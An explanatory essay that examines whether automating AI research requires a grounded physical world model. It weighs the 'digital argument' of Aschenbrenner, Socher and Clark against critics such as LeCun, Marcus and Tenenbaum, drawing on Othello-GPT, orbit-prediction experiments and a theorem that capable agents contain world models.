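# Does automating AI research require a model of the physical world?

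## The argument that AI research needs no knowledge of the physical world

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems by thinking of a change to the way a model learns, writing the code, running the experiment and reading the result. Its most advanced form is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

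The systems that would do this work are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to complete tasks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Current language models also read images and use software tools. Critics, probably the best known of whom is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that these models lack a grounded model of the physical world. Grounding connects words to the things they stand for through perception or action. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, while a language model learns it mostly from sentences about heavy things. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* makes a typical version of this criticism, which is that the models manipulate the symbols of physics without the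 physical experience behind them.

One reply, the digital argument, is that this criticism is irrelevant even if it is true. Machine learning researchers don't handle physical objects as part of the job. They write code, a computer runs it, and the result comes back as a number. On this view, a language model could be very bad at reasoning about cups, ramps and gravity and still do AI research. Judging the argument requires some idea of what the research consists of.

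### One cycle of machine learning research

For example, a researcher might want a small language model to predict text better within a fixed amount of computing time. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The program then compares those probabilities with the piece that actually came next to calculate the error, called the *loss*. The loss is usually the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit on that piece, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits.

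After each batch of text the program nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

A *training run* repeats this procedure, often many thousands of times, until the budget runs out. The learning rate sets the size of each nudge. If it is too small, the model barely improves before the run ends, and if it is too large, each correction overshoots and the loss may climb. The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a number the researcher picks before the run rather than one the program learns, like the number of layers in the network or the amount of text in a batch. In an official tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, one line of code chooses the loss, and the next passes the learning rate to the optimizer, the routine that updates the weights. The researcher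 can change the learning rate by editing a number in a text file.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher starts at a learning rate of 0.02 and gets a loss of 1.000 on text that the model did not see in training. Doubling the rate to 0.04 lowers the loss to 0.990, but doubling it again to 0.08 raises the loss to 1.030. She might try 0.05 next. Or she might suspect that 0.08 failed only because the model took large steps before it had learned anything, and rerun it with a rate that rises gradually from a low value. She might decide that 0.04 is good enough and work on the training data instead. The gain of 0.010 could also be luck, since each run begins from random weights, in which case the best use of the next hour is to repeat the run from a different random start. She picks one of these options and repeats the process with the new result.

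Each specific change of this kind is an *intervention*. The starting model, data, budget and measure of success stay fixed, and together they form the *research environment*. The measure of success can be the loss, but researchers often care about abilities that the loss shows only indirectly, such as solving mathematics problems. They measure these with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

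An *agent*, a language model that acts in steps, running code or tools and reading the results before it acts again, can run the same cycle. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) built a small public version called *autoresearch*. The agent may edit the file that holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop, but not the file that prepares the data and computes the score. Every run lasts five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. If the loss on unseen text falls, the agent keeps its change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. Karpathy measures the loss in bits per byte of text so that models that split text differently can be compared. The human writes the agent's instructions in ordinary prose.

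A research job includes more than this loop. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, whose work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, has since listed more than sixty tasks. Sources also differ on whether hardware work counts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, include the design and manufacture of better hardware where it improves AI, while Owen leaves out chip design. The digital argument covers only the work that researchers do at a keyboard and does not extend to manufacturing chips.

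### The steps of the argument

Written out, the digital argument has four steps:

1. Language models lack a grounded model of the physical world.
2. AI researchers do their work in code and measure its results there.
3. Such work needs no model of the physical world.
4. So the lack is no obstacle to automating AI research.

Step 1 is a concession to the critics. The argument is meant to hold whether or not step 1 is true, so someone who thinks the critics are wrong can drop it without weakening the argument.

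Step 2 is a claim about how a profession works, and the learning rate example fits it well. Builders of automated researchers have relied on this claim in choosing where to begin. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. They chose machine learning as its field because experiments there "typically occur entirely on the computer", a wording that allows for exceptions. They also think the same method could serve other sciences wherever a machine can run the experiments and collect the data, and they name automated chemistry laboratories as a candidate. On that view, machine learning is a convenient place to start but does not differ in principle from chemistry for this purpose.

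Step 3 moves from where the work happens to what the worker has to know, and it does not follow from step 2 alone. Some work done entirely at a computer requires a good deal of physical knowledge. An engineer who simulates the airflow over a wing never touches the wing, but she needs to know something about how air behaves. Step 3 therefore also has to rest on the subject matter of AI research. The researcher studies a program, and understanding how it behaves under a new learning rate does not require that kind of physical knowledge.

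It is easier to show that AI research needs no body than that it needs no knowledge of the physical world. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defines an agent as something that senses and acts in an environment in a continuous loop, and the environment may consist entirely of data. Karpathy's agent fits this definition because it acts by editing a file and senses by reading a loss figure. But the paper also treats grounding as indispensable, so it supports the claim that no physical knowledge is needed only if the numbers from a training run can provide that grounding.

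Step 4 follows from the first three, provided that "the lack" means the missing physical model and nothing else. People tend to hear more in it. They hear that language models have what AI research takes, or at least that complaints about missing world models have lost their force. That needs a further premise, which usually goes unspoken:

5. Language models lack no other predictive ability that AI research needs.

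The term "world model" makes it easy to overlook the argument's premise that the world being modelled must be physical. A world model is anything that predicts what state will follow from a given state and action. The state could be a cup at the edge of a table and the action a push. The state could also be a training setup and the action a doubled learning rate, in which case the model predicts the loss. A model that predicts the result of a machine learning experiment before anyone runs it is a *research world model*, and it doesn't need to know what happens to the cup. Similarly, a chess player doesn't need to know how to drive, but that doesn't tell us whether she can see four moves ahead.

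The argument has two possible conclusions, and much of the confusion around it comes from switching between them. The *weak conclusion* is that AI research needs no physical knowledge, so a language model's lack of it is no obstacle. Steps 2 and 3 are enough to support this. The *strong conclusion* is that missing world models of any kind are irrelevant to automating AI research, and it depends on premise 5. Evidence that parts of AI research depend on physical facts would count against the weak conclusion. Evidence that good experimenters rely on forecasts that language models cannot make would count against the strong one, even if every experiment ran in code. Neither conclusion implies that automation will succeed, since agents could have all the predictive ability they need and still be unreliable or lack the computers to run their experiments.

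### Who has made it

None of the argument's best-known proponents sets out all the steps, and they differ over which ones they accept.

Later writers tend to echo the version in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He was answering people who doubted that AI would soon transform the world because robotics is so hard. Aschenbrenner (2024) replied that "we don't need robotics" to automate AI research. He allowed that biology might require laboratory work, but said the jobs of AI researchers "can be done fully virtually", with computing power as the main limit. In his view, AI systems would be able to do machine learning research before they could walk around the office or make coffee. He described the job as reading the literature, coming up with questions, implementing experiments, interpreting the results and repeating,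 and he thought that AI could match or pass the best humans at it by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner concedes here that AI may lack bodily skill, which is a smaller concession than step 1 because a system without hands might still understand how to make coffee.

In support, he pointed out that some of the great advances in machine learning look simple: add a normalization step, add a layer's input back to its output, fix a bug. These examples show that an important change can be a line or two of code. They are weaker evidence that finding the change is simple, because a researcher could write any number of others just as short, and the examples are the few that turned out to work. In *Practicing AI research*, an account of his own working habits, AI researcher Jason Wei calls choosing ideas well "a huge multiplier on research impact".

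Aschenbrenner acknowledges the difficulty when he discusses computing power. A million extra researchers sharing the same computers cannot run a million times as many experiments, so they have to choose better ones. He describes how an intern at a leading AI company kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher would say they were unnecessary because he could already predict the results. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems could acquire such intuitions too, by reading the whole literature and training on the outcomes of millions of experiments. In effect, he accepts that the work needs a research world model and expects AI systems to acquire one. His essay therefore supports the weak conclusion but not the strong one, although the line about robotics, quoted alone, can seem to support both.

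Richard Socher, the chief executive of the search company You.com, gave the shortest version of the argument: "AI is code, and AI can code." Axios reported the remark in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* in January 2026, when Socher was starting a company to automate AI research. The remark combines step 2 with a claim about programming skill. In his next sentence, Socher said that closing the loop could automate the scientific method if it were done "in a correct way."

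That July, Socher (2026) described the loop in more detail in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks whether the gain is real and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. He wants such a system to become good at AI research first and then take on other sciences, for which he says it will need physical laboratories, among other things. So he claims independence from the physical world only for AI research. Premise 5 would matter when the system chooses the next experiment, because knowing how to code does not determine which experiment to code.

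Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the most detailed case in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026). He puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He too starts from the observation that AI systems are software and software is code. He says most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling again, which he calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. Of the three, he comes nearest to defending premise 5. He says research intuition helps in picking which settings to vary, but that this too can be automated, and he cites neural architecture search, an older technique in which a program looks for good network designs. That is a fair precedent for automating choices among options people have already specified, but it gives less support for automating the decision about which options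 to consider. Clark thinks AI can now automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is unclear how much of the research will follow.

Clark also does not rely on step 1. He credits language models with "general world modeling capabilities" and counts these among the reasons they already speed up science. Finding that AI research needs some kind of world model would not weaken his forecast, because he believes language models have one.

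Others deny premise 5. In *AI4AI needs its own "world model"*, the researcher Ziming Liu rejects, for now, the claim that AI for AI research "only needs language". He argues that the field does not yet have a mature language, meaning a settled body of concepts for what happens inside a model during training, so a language model with some extra training will not be enough. He would accept the claim once such a language exists, perhaps in two hundred years. He writes that a world model of the physical world should predict the future, capture the effects of interventions and answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and he wants the equivalent for AI research. His objection does not dispute steps 2 and 3, because it would apply even if all the work happened in code and involved no physical objects.

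## What a world model is

The idea of a world model is much older than language models. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. AI researchers took up the idea and now apply the term "world model" to so many kinds of system that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. The digital argument can easily cause the same confusion, because its weak conclusion is about one kind of world model and its strong conclusion is about all kinds.

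### State, action, next state

LeCun sums up a world model as "state, action, next state", where the action is one you imagine taking (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*, an interview in the journal *Daedalus*).

Since the result is often uncertain, the usual way to write this is as a probability:

p(next state | state, action)

The vertical bar means "given". In chess, if the state is a position and the action is a legal move, one next position has probability 1 and every other has probability 0. The outcome of pushing a cup off a table is less certain, and a good model might assign 0.7 to the cup breaking and 0.3 to it surviving. The researcher in the earlier example uses a world model, whether good or bad, if she assigns probabilities to the results of doubling her learning rate from 0.04 to 0.08, for example 0.2 to the loss falling, 0.5 to it rising a little and 0.3 to the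 run failing.

The state doesn't have to include everything. LeCun's example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing the position and speed of every molecule. He thinks much of science is finding descriptions that keep the details useful for prediction and leave out those nobody could predict. The action matters too, because it lets the model predict what would happen if someone intervened, as well as what will happen if no one does.

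This definition isn't limited to physics. LeCun's own examples are mostly physical (chemical compounds, patients, industrial processes, robots), and he thinks pure language models lack this kind of prediction. But he also describes a scientific theory as a world model. A scientist can use a theory to run a "virtual experiment", working out what a series of interventions would do to a system, and then run the real experiment to check. That description fits a training run as well as a chemical reaction. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that human world models cover other people's minds as well as physical things. Someone who rewrites a blunt email because she can guess how a colleague would take it is using a world model that involves hardly any physics.

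### Four meanings

People use "world model" for at least four things, which are easier to discuss under separate names.

| Name | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world model | A predictor of how objects and forces behave | Predicting that a pushed cup will fall |
| World model | Any predictor of the next state from a state and an action | The rules of chess |
| State representation | A record, inside a network, of a situation the network never observes directly, formed while it learns to predict sequences | An Othello board reconstructed from a list of moves |
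| Research world model | A predictor of the result of a machine learning experiment | Predicting the loss after a change of learning rate |

Physical world models and research world models cover different subjects, so a system could model one well and the other very badly.

The term "state representation", by contrast, describes what is inside a network and leaves open what the network can predict. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that some simple function can read the state off the network's internal activity. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into a position on a floor plan. Such a network could represent the robot's position without being able to predict where a left turn would take it. A program can also predict without a state representation. As they point out, a program could give the next tic-tac-toe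 board perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, but few people would say that it has a model of the game.

### Bodies and grounding

Researchers tend to discuss world models together with grounding and embodiment, probably because people have all three, but machines often have one without the others.

A chess engine has an exact world model because its programmers wrote in the rules that determine the next position from the current position and a move. It has no body, and nothing connects its symbol for a knight to a carved piece of wood. Arguably, it doesn't need that connection, because the rules of chess fully define a knight. If so, abstract subjects may need less grounding than physical ones, which would support the digital argument.

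A thermostat is nearly the opposite case. It has a very simple body, with a thermometer for sensing and a switch for acting, and it has a little grounding because its reading depends on the temperature of an actual room. But a basic thermostat only follows a rule such as "below 19 degrees, turn the heating on". It doesn't predict how warm the room will be in ten minutes. Some people would still call it a model of the room, because they take a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to mean that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem proves much less, because the "model" in it could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state.

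Video generators are harder to classify. Training on captioned video connects the word "cup" to how cups look, which is a kind of grounding, though it comes from recordings rather than the system's own actions. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data protection authority, does not count Sora and Veo as world models. They produce a fixed video, and a user cannot ask how the scene would have gone if someone had acted differently. Like Sora and Veo, Genie 2, a Google DeepMind system that generates a playable scene, has no body, but it responds to the player's actions and so fits LeCun's definition, at least for the minute or two that it can keep a game going.

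A world model doesn't depend on language either. Tenenbaum points to mice, which build internal models of the physical world without having any words. An agent doing machine learning research is closer to the chess engine than to the mouse, because it has no body and works on an abstract subject. Unlike the chess engine, though, it hasn't been programmed with the rules of its subject.

### A board inside a network

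A network might learn the rules from examples even if nobody programs them in. This is hard to check in ordinary language models, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a paragraph. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello, whose exact state can be written down. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

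The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-type network, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Given a list of squares such as "C5, E6", it had to predict the next one. It wasn't given the rules, a picture of the board, or any information about which player had made a move or which discs had changed colour. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02%.

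They then looked for the board with a *probe*, a small separate classifier. It takes the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, and guesses whether each square is black, white or empty. In the best layer, the guesses were wrong for 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong for about 26% on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the most important part of the experiment was an intervention. Li and colleagues altered the network's activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves included. Without the intervention, they averaged 2.68 errors against the same altered board. The method worked just as well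 on boards that no legal game could produce. So the network did use the board state that the probe found, or something very like it, to choose its moves.

Later work has mostly strengthened this result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. The original probes had looked for black and white. When the researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, a much simpler probe read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

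There are also signs that the network does not rely on its board alone to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game it often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, presumably through a shortcut that works when few squares are empty. This departs from the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it. The training data matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 study of a version trained on real championship games. That version could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even when both led to the same board. When the researchers swapped even a small fraction of its moves for other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained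 on random games did not have this problem. Cao and colleagues found that it follows the rules well for most of the game, though the probability of an illegal move rises to about 7% near the end.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks use the state of the board when learning new tasks. They gave each network small made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, and checked whether its answers agreed for different move sequences that led to the same board. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The network trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an identical one with no Othello training scored 0.71. Othello training did help the network learn to tell which player had more discs, with 96% accuracy against 75% without it. Vafa and colleagues think that the networks tend to group together boards that allow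 the same next moves. When they trained some networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong in places but still had the correct legal moves.

The grouping fits how the networks learn. Training rewards only the prediction of the next move, so representing a difference between two boards brings little immediate benefit if the difference doesn't affect that move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the grouping to this direct effect of the training signal. Learning to predict can therefore produce a state representation that wasn't an explicit training goal, but it will tend to be most precise where the training task required precision.

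### Good predictions without the law of gravity

Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules. Vafa and colleagues studied a harder case, the motion of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match.

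Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains these paths with one formula. The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, or something equivalent, it should have needed few examples to learn to output the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it some true forces as further training and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions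 and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

They also ran a smaller test on three general language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and the force at ten points along it, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the values at the other 440 points. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and the models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

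Ziming Liu, who argues that AI research needs its own world model, has since traced part of the failure to the way the experiment was set up. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Before training, nothing in the symbols showed which positions were close together, and the network never fully learned this. They gave their own network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make its predictions stable. When the network received the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton. When the network received only the last two positions, its activations encoded the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999.

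Networks of this type can learn to represent the force, but whether they do depends on small design choices. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with probes but did not repeat the harder test of whether the network transfers to a new task, so they answered only part of the original criticism. They also found that the network that represented ellipses predicted better than the one that represented forces, so accuracy alone would not have identified the network that had learned Newton's law.

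Neither experiment included any actions. An action would show whether a predictor had learned the law or only the ellipse. Suppose a planet is moving in a circle and its sun suddenly loses half its mass. A predictor that continues the ellipse would keep the planet in orbit. Under Newton's law, the planet leaves and never comes back. Its speed is √(GM/r), where M is the sun's original mass and r is the orbit's radius, and halving the sun's mass lowers the escape speed from √(2GM/r) to that same value. The same could happen in machine learning. A program that extends loss curves might accurately forecast the second half of a training run from the first half but fail to predict what a new optimizer would do.

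### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

The Othello and orbit experiments tested particular networks. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about any agent that is good enough at reaching goals, however it was built.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely. The agent has at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other eventually. Each goal is a sequence, such as "reach state A, then state B, then take action C", or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1 allows it to fall 10% short.

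Under these conditions, someone who knows only which action the agent would take for each goal can work out the environment's probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.05 if it can handle goals of 201 steps. Agents that can handle longer goals must contain more accurate models.

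The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a certain button turns on a light. We tell the agent that it will press the button 100 times and must commit to one of two bets: the light comes on at most *r* times, or it comes on more than *r* times. When *r* is 0, a good agent picks "more than *r*", unless the button hardly ever works. As we raise *r* one step at a time, the agent eventually switches to "at most *r*", and it should do so near the middle of the range of likely results. If it switches at about 70, the light comes on about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. This method uses only the agent's choices, so we don't need to look inside the agent or ask it for a probability.

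Richens and colleagues also show that this does not hold for an agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its next action. Such an agent may contain no world model, even if it always chooses correctly. To turn on a light, for example, it needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not whether the chance is 90% or 20%. The thermostat is roughly this kind of agent.

The conditions are strict, and few real agents would meet them. The researchers trained agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general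 agents and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. Both proofs show that the agent contains the information, but neither shows that it uses this information to plan.

### When the environment is a codebase

The environment in the theorem could be a robot's kitchen or the code and data for training a language model. In the second case, a state would consist of the current files, the settings and the results so far, and the actions would be editing files and launching runs. A goal might be "get the loss below 0.99, then halve the memory use without letting the loss rise above 1.00".

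AI research isn't fully reversible or observable. An agent can undo an edit but can't recover the computing time it has used, so it can't return to every earlier state. Karpathy's *autoresearch* comes closer to being reversible than most projects, because each run gets the same five minutes and the agent discards changes that don't help. The agent can read every file, but it can't directly observe everything that affects the result, because what a half-trained network has learned is spread over millions of weights.

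If an agent met the conditions, its choices would contain a good estimate of p(next result | training setup, intervention), which is a research world model for that codebase. They would not need to contain anything about cups or gravity, because the theorem yields a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent. This supports the weak conclusion of the digital argument but counts against the strong one, because an agent that can reach varied, multi-step research goals must have some kind of world model. A defender of the argument could reply, as Aschenbrenner in effect does, that AI systems will acquire the world model they need. The theorem is compatible with this reply, since it gives no reason to think that language models can't learn one.

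An agent could do useful research without meeting the theorem's conditions. In a loop like Karpathy's, each goal is one step long, so the exception for short-sighted agents may apply. An agent can also learn what a change does by running it. But the theorem compares the agent with an ideal one that already acts as if it knew the probabilities, and an agent that has to experiment first will do worse on goals that require an early commitment. How much this matters depends on how much a run costs.

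The theorem also guarantees very little about unlikely results. If an intervention works one time in a hundred (*P* = 0.01) and a perfect agent can handle goals of 201 steps, the formula allows an error of about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. The recovered model might not distinguish this intervention from one that never works, so an agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still judge unlikely results poorly.

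## What critics say language models lack, and whether abstract work needs it

LeCun's definition of a world model covers code as well as physical objects, but most of his complaints about language models concern the physical world. Someone could accept those complaints and still argue that AI research doesn't require a model of the physical world because the work is digital. This argument works only if the reasons behind the complaints apply only to physical things, and one of LeCun's reasons seems to apply equally to a training run.

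### Sensors, planning and the long tail

In LeCun and Manyika's interview, LeCun names three limitations of language models, one of which concerns data from cameras and other sensors. Nobody can predict everything a camera will record, because some of it is random and some depends on things out of view. Text is easier because the list of possible next words is finite, but nobody knows how to give a probability to every possible next frame of a video. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports LeCun's example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when you let go, but not which way. LeCun thinks that training a system to predict the direction too, along with every pixel of the scene, ruins the system because the task is impossible. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the scene into a more abstract description and predicts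 only that description, which can leave out the direction. He has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such systems, so he has a stake in the outcome.

His complaint about planning matters more for AI research. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- To act well in a new situation, an agent must predict what its actions will do before it takes them.
- It must then search for a series of actions whose predicted result meets its goal.
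- Language models do neither, because they just produce one piece of text after another.
- So language models cannot act reliably in new situations.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports the opening premise, at least for agents that can reach many different goals with many steps. The claim that language models don't search is harder to apply to current systems. LeCun allows that a system that generates many candidate answers and picks the best is doing a primitive kind of search, but he says it is no longer a pure language model. By that standard, an agent that writes a program, runs it and revises it isn't a pure language model either. LeCun also told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That absolute claim is hard to reconcile with the Othello network that tracked the effect of each move on a board it never saw,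 though Othello is a small game.

The remaining complaint is about what LeCun calls the long tail, the endless uncommon questions people can ask. Companies improve language models by training them on experts' answers, but the experts can cover only the common questions, so a system that seemed brilliant may look stupid when asked an uncommon one. This argument assumes that training on some questions does little to help a model answer others. LeCun notes an exception for programs and mathematical proofs. A computer can run or check these, so the system can grade its own work and doesn't need an expert for each question.

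### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often supports his case with some arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, which is 58 million seconds. Each eye sends the brain about a million bytes a second, so in four years the child takes in

2 × 10⁶ bytes per second × 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports Yann LeCun's estimate that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At about three bytes each, that is a little under 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much, a figure also given in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

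The arithmetic is correct, but the two amounts are about equal, so it doesn't show by itself that language models have too little data. The argument also depends on the premise that sight supplies something important that text leaves out. That may well be true of physics, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from them. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in seven billion bytes and learns little. Children who are born blind get no visual data and still learn to reason, although they learn about objects through touch and hearing. Current language models also train on images, so a conclusion about text alone now applies to fewer of them.

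French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* also reports him making a simpler point, that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, yet we still have no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. Scarce robot data might explain part of this gap, but the gap does suggest that the models lack something needed for physical work. It also supports the digital argument, because if models learned to write code before anyone could build a robot to clear a table, then writing code probably doesn't depend on whatever the robot lacks, which was Aschenbrenner's point about coffee.

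### Critics whose complaints reach further

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the neural networks of the time could not reliably learn abstract rules and apply them to cases unlike their training examples. He has since pointed out that language models sometimes make illegal chess moves even though they can reproduce the rules. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs, whereas LeCun wants to replace text prediction with a different kind of learned prediction.

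LeCun hopes that a network will acquire a world model by learning to predict, whereas Tenenbaum thinks that brains have the machinery for building world models from the start, and that this is why babies and mice learn so much from so little. His evidence against language models is their uneven performance. OpenAI's o1 scored among the top 0.1% of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest in December 2024, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

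These complaints are stronger objections to the digital argument than LeCun's. Chess, tic-tac-toe and school mathematics don't depend on physical objects, so a system that fails at them lacks something other than a body. If the same weakness affected machine learning experiments, premise 5 would be false. However, the scores are from models at least a year old, and failure at tic-tac-toe is weak evidence about how well a model would choose learning rates.

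Tenenbaum also describes a way around the problem. In a study from January 2025, models that could read images could name the colours of blocks in a stack but had trouble matching people's judgments about whether it would stand. A program that rebuilds the scene and runs it forward with rough physics, as a video game does, matches those judgments well. Tenenbaum and his colleagues had a language model translate verbal descriptions of such scenes into simulation code, then ran the code. The results predicted people's judgments almost as well as simulations built from images. So a language model with poor physical intuition can sometimes compensate by writing a world model as code. An agent could try to simulate a training run in the same way, but it would have to know which causes to include. In Tenenbaum's examples, cognitive scientists had written at least part of the code.

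### A small text model and a much larger one

In October 2026 LeCun offered new evidence that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn about the world. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) used 1,024 captioned pictures to test how far text models and DINOv2, a network trained on images, represent the same things as similar. For each picture, they found the ten pictures closest to it in DINOv2 and the ten captions closest to its caption in the text model. The score is the share of those captions that belong to those pictures, which would be 1 for a perfect match and is about 0.01 by chance.

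The researchers' own text model, which has 109 million weights and never saw a picture, learned to give similar internal representations to different texts about the same picture. It scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. A network the same size as the researchers' model, trained on the same texts to predict the next word, scored 0.111. They argue that two captions of one photograph have little in common except the scene, whereas the beginning and end of a document also share the author's wording and style, so a network that predicts one from the other uses some of its capacity on style. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, networks trained separately on images and on text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs match up the same scenes.

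This result is narrower than the claim in Cadot (2026), *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, that it may prove size doesn't make a language model good. A score of 0.184 means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about one and a half for the large model. An image captioning system wrote two of the three texts for each picture, so the text model received information from images indirectly. In a smaller comparison, replacing those captions with a paraphrase made from text alone cut the score from 0.107 to 0.060. One of the best model's four training runs reached only 0.121, although the average of the four was still higher than the score of every language model tested. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024.

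The bigger limit is that the test involves no actions. Balestriero and LeCun say their analysis doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind that would count as world models. The small model can recognize that two captions describe similar scenes, but it can't write code or predict what would happen if someone pushed the cup.

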